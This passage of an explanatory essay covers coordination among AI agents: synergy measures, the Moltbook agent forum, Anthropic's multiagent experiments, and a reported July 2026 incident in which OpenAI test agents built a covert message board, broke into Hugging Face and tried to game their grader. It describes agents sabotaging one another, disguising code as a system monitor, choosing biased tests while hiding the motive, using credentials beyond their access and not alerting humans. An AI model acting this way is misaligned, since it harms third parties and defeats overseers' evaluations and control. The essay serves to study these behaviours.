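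The results also depend on how Riedl prepared the data. When he used three categories instead of two, only 5.8% of groups had a significant whole-minus-parts score, barely more than chance would produce, although the groups taken together still showed an effect. For the pairwise score with three categories, the choice of correction reversed the result:

| What Riedl removed from the guesses first | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
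|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's steady trend over time | *p* = 0.0004 | *p* = 0.000003 | *p* = 0.991 |
| What an agent that only halves the range would do | *p* = 0.999 | *p* = 0.896 | *p* = 0.025 |

Riedl considers the second correction stricter because it removes patterns that agents could produce by following the feedback independently. This is a good reason to prefer it, and it supports his view that the third prompt is special. But a *p*-value of 0.025 is weak evidence after so many tests. The halving agents are also identical and have no random variation, so they don't show how much synergy could come from adding up ten varied guesses, as with the strangers' jar.

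Winning also ends the game, so the groups that coordinate best produce the least data. Groups that fail have more time to develop patterns, which can make synergy seem linked to failure. Riedl partly avoided this problem by comparing only the first ten rounds, but that made the records even shorter.

These results come from a single game and from models available by 2025. The agents were linked only by the feedback, which carries at most one bit per round. This is somewhat like the way the load linked the ants, but an ant feels a pull with a direction and a strength, while these agents learn only whether they were above or below the hidden number. A team whose members can explain their plans to each other might score very differently.

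### A common test for emergence

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that other researchers should use the same approach. Rosas had helped develop the original theory. The two object that people call a system emergent whenever it seems to be more than the sum of its parts, without saying what would prove them wrong. They propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for its task.

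Researchers have also used "emergent" in a different sense, for an ability that appears suddenly as language models get larger. Critics have replied that some of these jumps come from the way a test is scored. Riedl and Rosas's criterion doesn't depend on a jump in scores, because it concerns how information is divided among parts.

It does depend on several other choices, one of which is what to count as a part. If an electrician treats the two staircase switches as a single control panel, the panel alone is enough to tell whether the light is on, and the synergy disappears. Rosas and colleagues had already written in 2020 that emergence is always relative to a chosen division into parts.

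Another is the rule for redundancy. Suppose an alarm sounds only if two sensors are both triggered, and each is triggered half the time, independently of the other. The rule Riedl used in his experiment gives 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also work through this case with a different method, which measures how much someone could reveal about the alarm without revealing anything about either sensor alone, and get 0.31 bits. Both methods find synergy here, but whether one team appears to have more of it than another could depend on the method.

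Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory doesn't settle these choices. They ask researchers to state them, try at least one alternative, and compare the result with a suitable baseline. They also warn that a negative whole-minus-parts score is inconclusive. If the individual agents predict almost nothing, a positive score may reflect only how predictable the group's total is.

Riedl and Rosas respond to the objection that simpler statistics would do by saying that many of these mix synergy with redundancy. Suppose a single number measures the balance between the two, and it rises after a team gets new instructions. The members may have begun to complement each other, or they may only have stopped duplicating each other's work. This is a good argument for keeping the two apart, but a weaker one for calculating synergy in every study, since the estimates need a lot of data and Riedl's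 own results changed with the method. Riedl and Rosas accept part of this, and say the theory can also help researchers understand what simpler tests measure. Both have worked on the method for years, so their support for it isn't independent.

Their criterion is also very broad. They apply it to people who answer questions with the help of an AI system, and argue that if the system prompts someone to remember a fact they couldn't recall alone, the recovered fact counts as synergy by definition. By that standard, two friends also form an emergent system when one helps the other remember something.

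### Structure without goals

Synergy doesn't make a group an agent. The ten lamps score 0.53 bits, but they have no goals and don't represent their surroundings. Rosas and colleagues call such patterns causal, but with purely observational data they mean that one thing predicts another, which can happen without one acting on the other. Riedl warns against reading sophisticated cognition or consciousness into his results, and notes that similar structure arises in very simple systems, such as models of contagion.

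A group can also act as one without a high score. Five copies of a database that always hold the same records are almost perfectly redundant, so they would score far below zero, even though a customer can't tell them from a single copy. The workers who vote by majority on a safety device might score higher, because their decision depends on a combination of votes. The score is better at finding members who complement each other than members who agree.

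Riedl's groups have more of what an agent needs than the lamps do. They have a target, get very crude feedback on how far they are from it, and change what they do in response. But each model has the same target in its own instructions and gets the same feedback, so ten models acting separately might produce much of this behaviour.

An experimenter could test this by having ten agents play as usual but receive feedback recorded from another group's game. The agents would still share an input, but no agent's guess could affect what the others receive. If they scored as high as they did with feedback from their own game, the score would not be evidence that the members respond to each other.

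## AI agents on open forums

On an open forum, an agent can write anything to everyone, whereas the agents in Riedl's game learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is an open forum for AI agents. Much like on Reddit, agents post in communities, comment on each other's posts and vote on them, but people can only watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps a language model working on its owner's machine and regularly prompts it to go through a checklist.

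*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such a large population would solve problems together without anyone organising it. The researchers posted tasks with known answers through "probing agents", accounts that looked like ordinary members, and left the other agents to respond.

Li and colleagues put Moltbook's population at over two million agents, but far fewer took part. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 200,000 agents verified by a human. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) counts 175,021 agents that had posted or commented by the end of March, and only 79,643 of them had done so at least five times.

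### Three tasks and very few replies

The hardest task used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions that leading models couldn't reliably answer. One question is how many paired tendons a certain small hummingbird bone supports.

The second task used 103 school maths problems, with the necessary facts spread over several comments. For example, one post asks for Ara's total basketball score over four years. Other probing agents add that she has been on the team for four years, plays 40 games a year and scores 21 points a game. An agent can work out the total, 4 × 40 × 21 = 3,360, only if it reads the comments as well as the post.

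The third task was a counting game. Each of 50 posts gave a starting number and a rule, such as counting in threes, and an agent only had to write the next number.

| Task | Posts | Posts that no other agent commented on | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 4 questions with a correct comment |
| Facts spread over comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments correct |

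Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% of the expert questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. On Moltbook, at least one comment gave the right answer to four of the questions (0.19%), and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer to three (0.14%). So in at least one thread, an agent gave the right answer but the discussion didn't settle on it.

Most of the gap comes from questions that got no replies. On the 35 questions that drew any comments, Moltbook's agents got four right, GPT-5.2 got five and Sonnet 4.6 got seven. In Li and colleagues' second set of results for the same questions, GPT-5.2 got three and Sonnet 4.6 got six, so differences this small mean little. Both models answered with extended reasoning switched off, and would probably have done better with it on. The results therefore give no sign that the group outperformed a single model, but they can't show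 how much worse the commenting agents did.

Of the 111 comments on the expert questions, 76.5% were superficial or irrelevant, such as praise for an interesting post. Only 9% contained correct or partly useful reasoning. Li and colleagues also removed the comments that stated an answer and showed the remaining discussion to nine models. Three then did better on the questions, five did worse and one did the same.

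The maths problems produced only 17 comments, but these were much better. Twelve tried to solve the problem, and eleven of those succeeded. Li and colleagues conclude that agents could often combine information from several contributors but rarely took part. The agents that replied chose to do so, so they may have been more capable than the rest, though school arithmetic should be easy for any model they were likely to be running.

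In the counting game, 17 comments were spread over 15 posts, so at least 13 posts got exactly one comment and no game can have gone further than three steps. Every agent on Moltbook could read what the others had written, but what one agent wrote rarely affected what another did, so the open channel didn't make the group integrated.

### Unseen or ignored

The probing posts were much less likely to get a comment than ordinary ones. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million Moltbook posts from the 40 days up to 9 March and found that 40.4% had at least one comment. The share for the expert questions was 1.6%. Comments on ordinary posts had been more common earlier. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), by three of the researchers behind the Superminds Test, puts the share at 81% for posts up to 8 February.

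Li and colleagues considered whether their design had caused the low engagement. They showed that threads across Moltbook are shallow and that most replies are poor, which supports their claims about the quality of discussion. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found the same shallowness in the platform's first days, when 94.6% of posts received a comment but only 6.5% of comments received a reply. But shallow threads and poor replies don't explain why so few agents replied to the probing posts at all.

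Many posts may have gone unanswered because few agents saw them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a post got a response was its author's karma, a score based on votes, and that newcomers with none were largely invisible. Posts of ten words or fewer got a response 16.6% of the time, compared with 84.8% for those of 500 words or more. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), 0.16% of posts received 52.8% of all comments, or about 1,700 each.

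From 25 February, an agent also had to solve a garbled maths puzzle before its post became publicly visible. In the following week, about two thirds of posts were still pending. If a probing agent failed the puzzle, nobody could have answered its question. Li and colleagues don't report how many agents saw their posts, and Li, Han and Zhang say it isn't feasible to log what an agent was shown.

Adding more agents to a forum doesn't necessarily get each post more attention. Suppose every agent reads 25 posts a day and writes one. The average post then gets 25 readers whether there are a thousand agents or a million, because each new agent adds a post as well as a reader. If agents also start posting faster than others can comment, the average post gets less attention. In early February, Moltbook told its agents to check in every half hour instead of every four hours, and the share of posts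 with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%.

Another explanation is the agents' instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents carry out the steps in their checklist and ignore softer advice, such as a recommendation to upvote helpful posts. Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen agents on Moltbook and also found that instructions mattered. One agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, while one told to explain things averaged 261.

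The evidence from changes to Moltbook's checklist is weaker than Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest. A limit on what new agents could do cut their first-day activity by 88%. But after a new checklist made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority around 1 March, the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. A step telling agents to upvote raised the share of comments with an upvote only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The data cover just four days after this change, so agents may have responded more later. Still, stopping agents from acting seems to have been much easier than getting them to interact.

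The agents also had little reason to solve the problems. Moltbook offered no reward for taking part, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out that the agents had other work, such as being personal assistants or programmers. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that coordination may depend on a shared task with real consequences, which Moltbook lacked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had such a task and acted jointly through a message board.

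Moltbook's agents wrote 6.7 million comments in 40 days without rewards, so a lack of rewards can't explain silence by itself. It better explains why so few comments were useful. An agent whose checklist includes commenting can complete that item by praising a post, which takes less work than solving the problem in it.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing the same threads to a random sample of Moltbook's agents and telling half of them to answer any question they can. If the agents without that instruction usually answered too, agents probably hadn't seen the original posts. If only the instructed agents answered, the checklist would be the more likely cause.

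### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

A poorly connected group can fail even if all its members are active, because they may duplicate or undo each other's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes both problems, as well as an experiment that went better.

In that experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They had identical instructions, a virtual machine each and a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code. The results for Claude Mythos Preview were:

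| | With a forum | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

Anthropic cautions that about half of the 266 flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Excluding those, the group with a forum found about 5 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate.

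The agents with a forum built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, so they may have benefited from talking to each other. But they could also search wherever they expected to find flaws most easily, and this freedom might account for the rest of their advantage. A third group with the same freedom but no forum would have shown how much the forum contributed.

This task also required little integration. If one agent misses a flaw, the flaws that others have found are still valid.

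### Discussion that leaves out the decisive facts

Another of Anthropic's experiments tested whether groups could combine what their members knew when everyone took part. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts favoured the right one.

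Suppose four agents are choosing whether to hire Ann or Bea. All four know that Ann has two advantages over Bea, and each also knows of a different serious complaint about Ann. They hire Ann if they discuss only what they all know, but choose Bea if they share everything, because they then see all four complaints.

After discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Most groups would have done better by tossing a coin, because the facts they shared were misleading.

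Anthropic compares this with human groups, whose members often don't mention what only they know, or don't press it once the others seem to agree. So even if every agent on Moltbook had seen the probing posts and replied, they might still have combined little of what they knew.

### Eighteen agents with the same plan

Anthropic also had groups of agents build a text-based fantasy game together. In an early version, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them each created a separate line of work in the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This suggests that most of them had the same idea of where to begin, though it doesn't prove that they all went on to write the same code.

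In another test, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

Identical agents with identical instructions tend to react alike, which can cause congestion when they share a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that asked for a turn 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

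Agents can reduce such collisions by dividing up the work, but they may then stop working together. In later versions of the game experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours with a forum and a shared copy of the code. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were merged. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them.

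Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing substantial work on other agents' files. Giving the agents set roles or a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

### Three languages for one program

In the last of these experiments, Anthropic gave three agents tasks that couldn't all succeed. All three ran the same model, and each had to rewrite a program on a shared machine in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

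The agents were strongly coupled, since each could quickly undo what another did. In the AWS outage, one automated process had overwritten another's newer plan by accident. Here, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another. They disabled each other's accounts, disguised their own code as another agent's and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. One Opus 4.8 agent named its program to look like a system health monitor.

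With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking the others out or didn't end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The agents worked out that the others simply had conflicting instructions, removed their malicious code and often asked a human to decide. But greater capability didn't always make the agents more peaceful, as the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

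These agents ran on the same model but had different instructions, so they didn't share a goal. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less alike than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all be versions of Claude. It doesn't consider the failures permanent, but it doesn't expect them to disappear just because models become more intelligent.

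In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict with a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen choosing them for that reason. When Rust won, the other two agents accepted the result and handed over the program. All three now had the same goal for the shared machine, because two of them had given up the tasks their users had set.

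## The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of cybersecurity tests called ExploitGym, each in its own closed environment with its own task. Unlike Moltbook's agents, which had an open channel but rarely used it to solve anything together, these agents weren't supposed to have one. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and within days roughly 700 had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how ExploitGym's automatic grader worked.

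The most detailed account of how the agents came to act together is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the researchers are from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one is from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had access to the agents' messages and chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works out what to do. Unlike someone watching a film of Searle's dancers, they could read the reasons that agents gave for joining in. However, a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what drives it.

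### Six days with 1,300 logs

Wijk and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had 1.2 million entries from the message board and logs of about 1,300 runs, most of them extremely long. This was too much for them to read in that time, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one investigator half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation". The model made mistakes that they sometimes caught only much later, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading.

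Wijk and colleagues worry in particular that the model exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. If it did, accounts of impressive teamwork need more checking than those of poor coordination.

The data were also incomplete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and could find the point in the logs where 93 of them were written. They think they have a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. OpenAI chose the period they could study, which ended on 13 July, and removed some details before publication. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves.

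The logs cover only agents that used the board, which is a larger gap for judging what the board contributed. "Tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, so at most about 6% joined. The others had similar tasks and no link, so they would make a good comparison group, but they aren't in the data.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (25 September 2026) uses evidence that the agents left in public to describe many previously unknown behaviours. METR's estimates of the number of agents involved were still the standard ones in November, when Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) repeated them with their caveats.

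### Alike before the first message

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one model, an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents can't break into 30–40% of the targets that way. Many agents were therefore stuck for the same reason, and they were all trying to pass.

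The agents also faced the same incentive. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* relays an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors, who point out that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted failure or was caught cheating. An agent that couldn't pass honestly lost nothing by trying to cheat. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

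OpenAI accidentally tested how much the group's formation depended on this likeness. According to SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), OpenAI's agents had been using an improvised message board since May. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the software that held the board, which erased every message. The runs that began on 7 July inherited nothing from the old board, but within a day some of them had started a new one. About five hours later, another agent that didn't know about the new board started a second, which became the main board.

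Erasing the messages cut off communication between the agents, but it didn't change the models or their impossible tasks. New agents with no memory of the earlier communication soon re-established it, so in this case the communication resulted from the agents' similarity.

### From 53 agents to 1,200

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible and asked whether anyone had an idea. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

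In more than half of their text messages, the agents shared information or ideas, and in over a quarter they asked for something. Only about one in twenty messages was explicit coordination, such as claiming a job or telling others to wait. The agents also answered each other, which agents on Moltbook seldom did. By a strict count that probably misses many replies, nearly 25,000 of about 63,000 text messages were replies to or from a named agent.

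The messages were short and cryptic, but the agents reading them often seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. A copy of the sender can fill in some of what a message leaves out, because it would have meant the same thing by the same words. But it can't guess things that only the sender knows, such as what the sender found in its own environment.

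Reading the board itself began to take a lot of tokens. By the evening of 9 July, the list of messages took up 14 megabytes, or more than three million tokens at the usual estimate of four characters per token. One agent set up a personal mailbox to avoid the long list, but no other agent wrote to it. The next day a second agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first. This time others copied it, and by 13 July the agents had put about 19,500 messages in mailboxes.

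### A coordinator nobody appointed

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent, which the investigators call PHASEONE[big], introduced itself to PHASEONE10841. The two had the same task, but PHASEONE[big] had a much larger remaining work budget. PHASEONE10841 decided to hand over its research and sent its notes to PHASEONE[big], which referred to PHASEONE10841 as its predecessor.

The new agent, PHASEONE[big], reasoned that it should delegate instead of handling everything itself. The agents with impossible tasks shared the aim of making the grader accept them, and PHASEONE[big] divided this aim into several lines of work and gave out hundreds of assignments. It sent roughly 20% of the assignments on the board on 9 July and 5% by 11 July, and about 10% over all the periods when it was active.

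Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to other agents. Of 30 runs that the investigators sampled, 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Even 15% would mean that one agent had directed some of the work of nearly 200 others.

Still, agents other than PHASEONE[big] made about 90% of assignments. Unlike the orchestrator of a designed team, it had influence only to the extent that other agents took up its requests.

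The agents also developed rules for things they shared. An agent could "own" a file, so that only the owner was allowed to change it. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait and STOP to tell them to stop. A proposal could go ahead if nobody answered with a VETO.

One case resembles how copies of a database replace a failed leader. A team depended on a file that only agent B was allowed to write. The file disappeared, and B didn't answer. Agent D had a copy but hesitated, because restoring it would break the rule. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

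The board's rules, unlike Raft's, worked only if agents chose to follow them. One agent made a riskier proposal, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none did. Another found that someone had changed its team's shared code despite a HOLD, and couldn't tell whether the change was careless or hostile.

The agents also could not be sure who had written a message. On 13 July an agent posted under another's name by mistake and set off an action that nobody had wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent obeyed a signed instruction without checking the signature.

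A veto could still stop an agent from carrying out a plan. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but wasn't sure this was appropriate and asked the board for consent. Another agent, which was probably taking part in the attack itself, vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it.

### Runs given up for the group

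An agent working alone couldn't learn some facts about the grader, because the grader ran only after the agent had submitted its work and stopped. With the board, an agent could arrange for others to receive what the grading of its work revealed. A larger budget wouldn't have given a lone agent this ability, so these experiments are the clearest evidence that the link between agents let the group do something its members couldn't do alone.

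The first attempts, on 9 July, produced several false alarms, and the agents responsible apologised. Interest faded until PHASEONE[big] put other agents in charge of the project and told them to recruit volunteers that were close to the end of their budgets. The attempts on 10 July failed. Early on 11 July, a dozen or more agents offered help to one promising volunteer, whose run sent back one small fact about the grader. Later volunteers used this fact to plan their own experiments.

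In other experiments, the volunteer risked something it needed for its own task. In one, an agent agreed to try an action that might permanently crash its environment, said it would report back, and then went silent. Over the next ten minutes the others became increasingly worried and much more cautious, and they eventually told everyone not to repeat the test.

Many volunteers believed they had little to lose, because they had already seen the answer to their task by a route that wasn't allowed and expected the grader to disqualify them. Recruiters used this belief to pressure them. One volunteer with a very large remaining budget worried about wasting it, but concluded that its prospects might be close to zero and that sacrifice was rational. Another promised to take part, tried to delay by two hours, and seems to have given in after a recruiter told it to honour its commitment.

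Suppose an agent gives itself a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment has a 10% chance of making 200 other agents one percentage point more likely to pass. If it volunteers, the group can expect to gain 0.1 × 200 × 0.01 = 0.2 passes and lose 0.02, so an agent that cares about other agents' results as much as its own should volunteer. If its own chance of passing were 30%, it should refuse, because the expected loss of 0.3 passes would exceed the gain.

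The agent that first proposed the experiments on the grader made a similar calculation. It had prepared its own experiment but removed it minutes before submitting its work, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the small benefit. One would expect this from separate agents that give some weight to each other's success. If they had cared only about the group, their own chances would have mattered no more than anyone else's, and recruiters would have had less need to plead with them.

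### Hundreds of agents change course

Until 11 July, attacking Hugging Face was a side project. Early that morning, one agent reported a breakthrough, and a second reproduced it and posted the result. A third decided this was more important than what it had been doing, raised an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work.

At that point, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours. The share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% during the day, though some may have joined only briefly. Ninety per cent of 533 is 480, so about 200 of the roughly 700 attackers were newer arrivals, who joined very quickly after finding the board.

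The agents' final aim stayed the same, since most of them hoped to learn about the grader. What changed, within hours, was the means they were using. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier runs | 89 |
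| Tools and credentials that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, only a quarter of the agents joined because of an assignment or a division of labour. PHASEONE[big] didn't lead the attack. Other agents took over as coordinators once the attack was under way, and several hundred agents changed direction mostly on their own initiative.

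The agents were nearly identical, wanted the same thing and read the same news, so each could have switched without caring what the others did, like drivers leaving a motorway after a traffic warning. But the drivers' warning comes from a radio station outside the group. The agents' news came from one member, was checked by another, and then determined what hundreds of others did. That made the board much better integrated than the panicking crowd, which never learned of its second exit.

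Seeing others take part also influenced agents. One recognised that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident*, which summarises OpenAI's report, says the board made some agents more willing to take risks.

An experimenter could separate the two influences in a harmless simulation by telling some fresh copies only about a breakthrough and telling others that hundreds of agents were already acting on it. If the second group joined more often, the 11 July switch happened partly because agents followed the crowd.

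Because nearly all the agents switched quickly to one lead, work on other approaches dropped off, and the lead produced little of use against the grader. The agents lost diversity by seeing each other's breakthroughs, as the students in Zurich did by seeing each other's guesses.

### A mistake that nobody corrected

The agents probably didn't need to search for information about the grader. Within hours of the board's first message, agents had worked out how to produce the flags. They didn't rely on the flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check their logs and fail them for not using the specified flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags.

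Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* ("The referee who wasn't even there", 2026) explains the attack as the result of human design errors and a false belief the agents shared, not a conspiracy of machines. The agents had a single view of their situation, as a group agent should, even though that view was wrong.

The agents ran on nearly the same model and had read the same paper, so they made the same error, and a thousand of them judged little better than one would have. They also had no easy way to discover the error, because an agent that handed in its flag stopped before it could tell the others whether it had passed.

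The agents did better where evidence kept arriving. Their environments restarted without warning, in waves, and some agents tried to predict the next wave. One announced a pattern based on very little evidence, and others soon showed that it was wrong. Even so, a later prediction persuaded some volunteers to hurry their experiments, and the expected wave didn't come.

### What the coordination achieved

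By 13 July the agents hadn't found a general way to fool the grader, which was their main goal. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several smaller milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. But they also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted the agents. Without a comparison group of agents that couldn't communicate, we can't tell whether the group reached these milestones because its agents communicated or because a thousand of them were trying.

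Some of the effort was wasted. PHASEONE[big] complained that too many agents were duplicating each other's work. Teams clashed over shared files and code, and one agent considered keeping a method off the board so that the swarm wouldn't spoil it before the agent had finished. A few agents offered to look after another agent's file if it did the same for theirs. Such bargains were rare, but agents with a single common interest wouldn't need them.

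A few agents held back for ethical reasons. One recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to take no part. Another kept using credentials it shouldn't have had, but wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, while others reported what they had seen to the board, as if it were the proper authority.

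These refusals show that being in the group didn't determine what an agent would do. But there were so few that they are at least as much evidence of how alike the agents were, because in a crowd of 700 people, more than a handful would probably object.

### When most of the runs stopped

At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. They probably hadn't run out of budget, because no agent on the board had discussed a common deadline. The investigators suspect an outside process ended their runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had picked out eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all of them were gone by early that morning. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

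The drop in activity after the leaders stopped doesn't show that the group couldn't function without them, because many ordinary members stopped at the same time. If 400 of 500 agents stop and the other 100 carry on as before, activity falls by 80% even if the leaders made no difference. The attack had also produced little that helped with the grader, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked them out.

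Stopping only the coordinators, or comparing how much each surviving agent did before and after, would give stronger evidence. Events on 13 July suggest that coordinators were replaceable, since another agent was by then directing much of the remaining work. After that date, another set of agents found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. Like the ants that replace tired carriers, newcomers could continue what others had begun, because the board's record outlasted the agents that wrote it.

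### Swarm, society or single agent

The agents called themselves a "swarm" before anyone else did. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also used the word and warned of what a more capable swarm could do. The word suits the morning of 11 July, when hundreds of similar agents turned in the same direction with little central control. It suits the rest of the week less well, because the agents had names, looked up precedents and asked each other for consent, which ants carrying a load together don't do.

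In *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, Leech and Fraser (2026) call the agents a complex society, citing their group identity, dialect, merit-based hierarchy, and spontaneous cooperation that extended to self-sacrifice. Mother Jones reports that David Rein of METR, who didn't work on the investigation, also described a "mini-society".

The division of labour and the rules support this description. The dialect is weaker evidence, because the board limited messages to a few dozen words and the agents would have written tersely anyway. A society also usually contains people with many different aims, whereas nearly all of these agents were trying to get past the same grader. In this respect they were more like a new firm with one project and no settled management.

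One can argue that the group was a single agent because it had an aim, a picture of its situation and the ability to act on both, and because it responded to what its members discovered. But Pettit's standard requires a group to have a way to make decisions and stick to them. In this group, a veto bound only the agents that respected it. If an OpenAI engineer had posted a question asking what the agents intended to do next, several hundred of them could have answered, and no answer would have committed the others.

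Lewis-Martin's criterion is whether the parts would run down without each other. It fits most of these agents poorly, because they could have gone back to their own tasks. Rovane's criterion, a shared rational point of view, fits some of the volunteers better. For a moment at least, they decided what to do with their own runs based on what everyone would gain. The volunteer that tried to delay was still weighing the shared point of view against its own.

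The description also affects prediction. Someone who knew the model, its aim and the morning's news could have predicted what most agents would do on 11 July by studying one of them. To predict that D would wait before restoring B's file, or which agent would give up its run, they would also have needed to know what had happened on the board.
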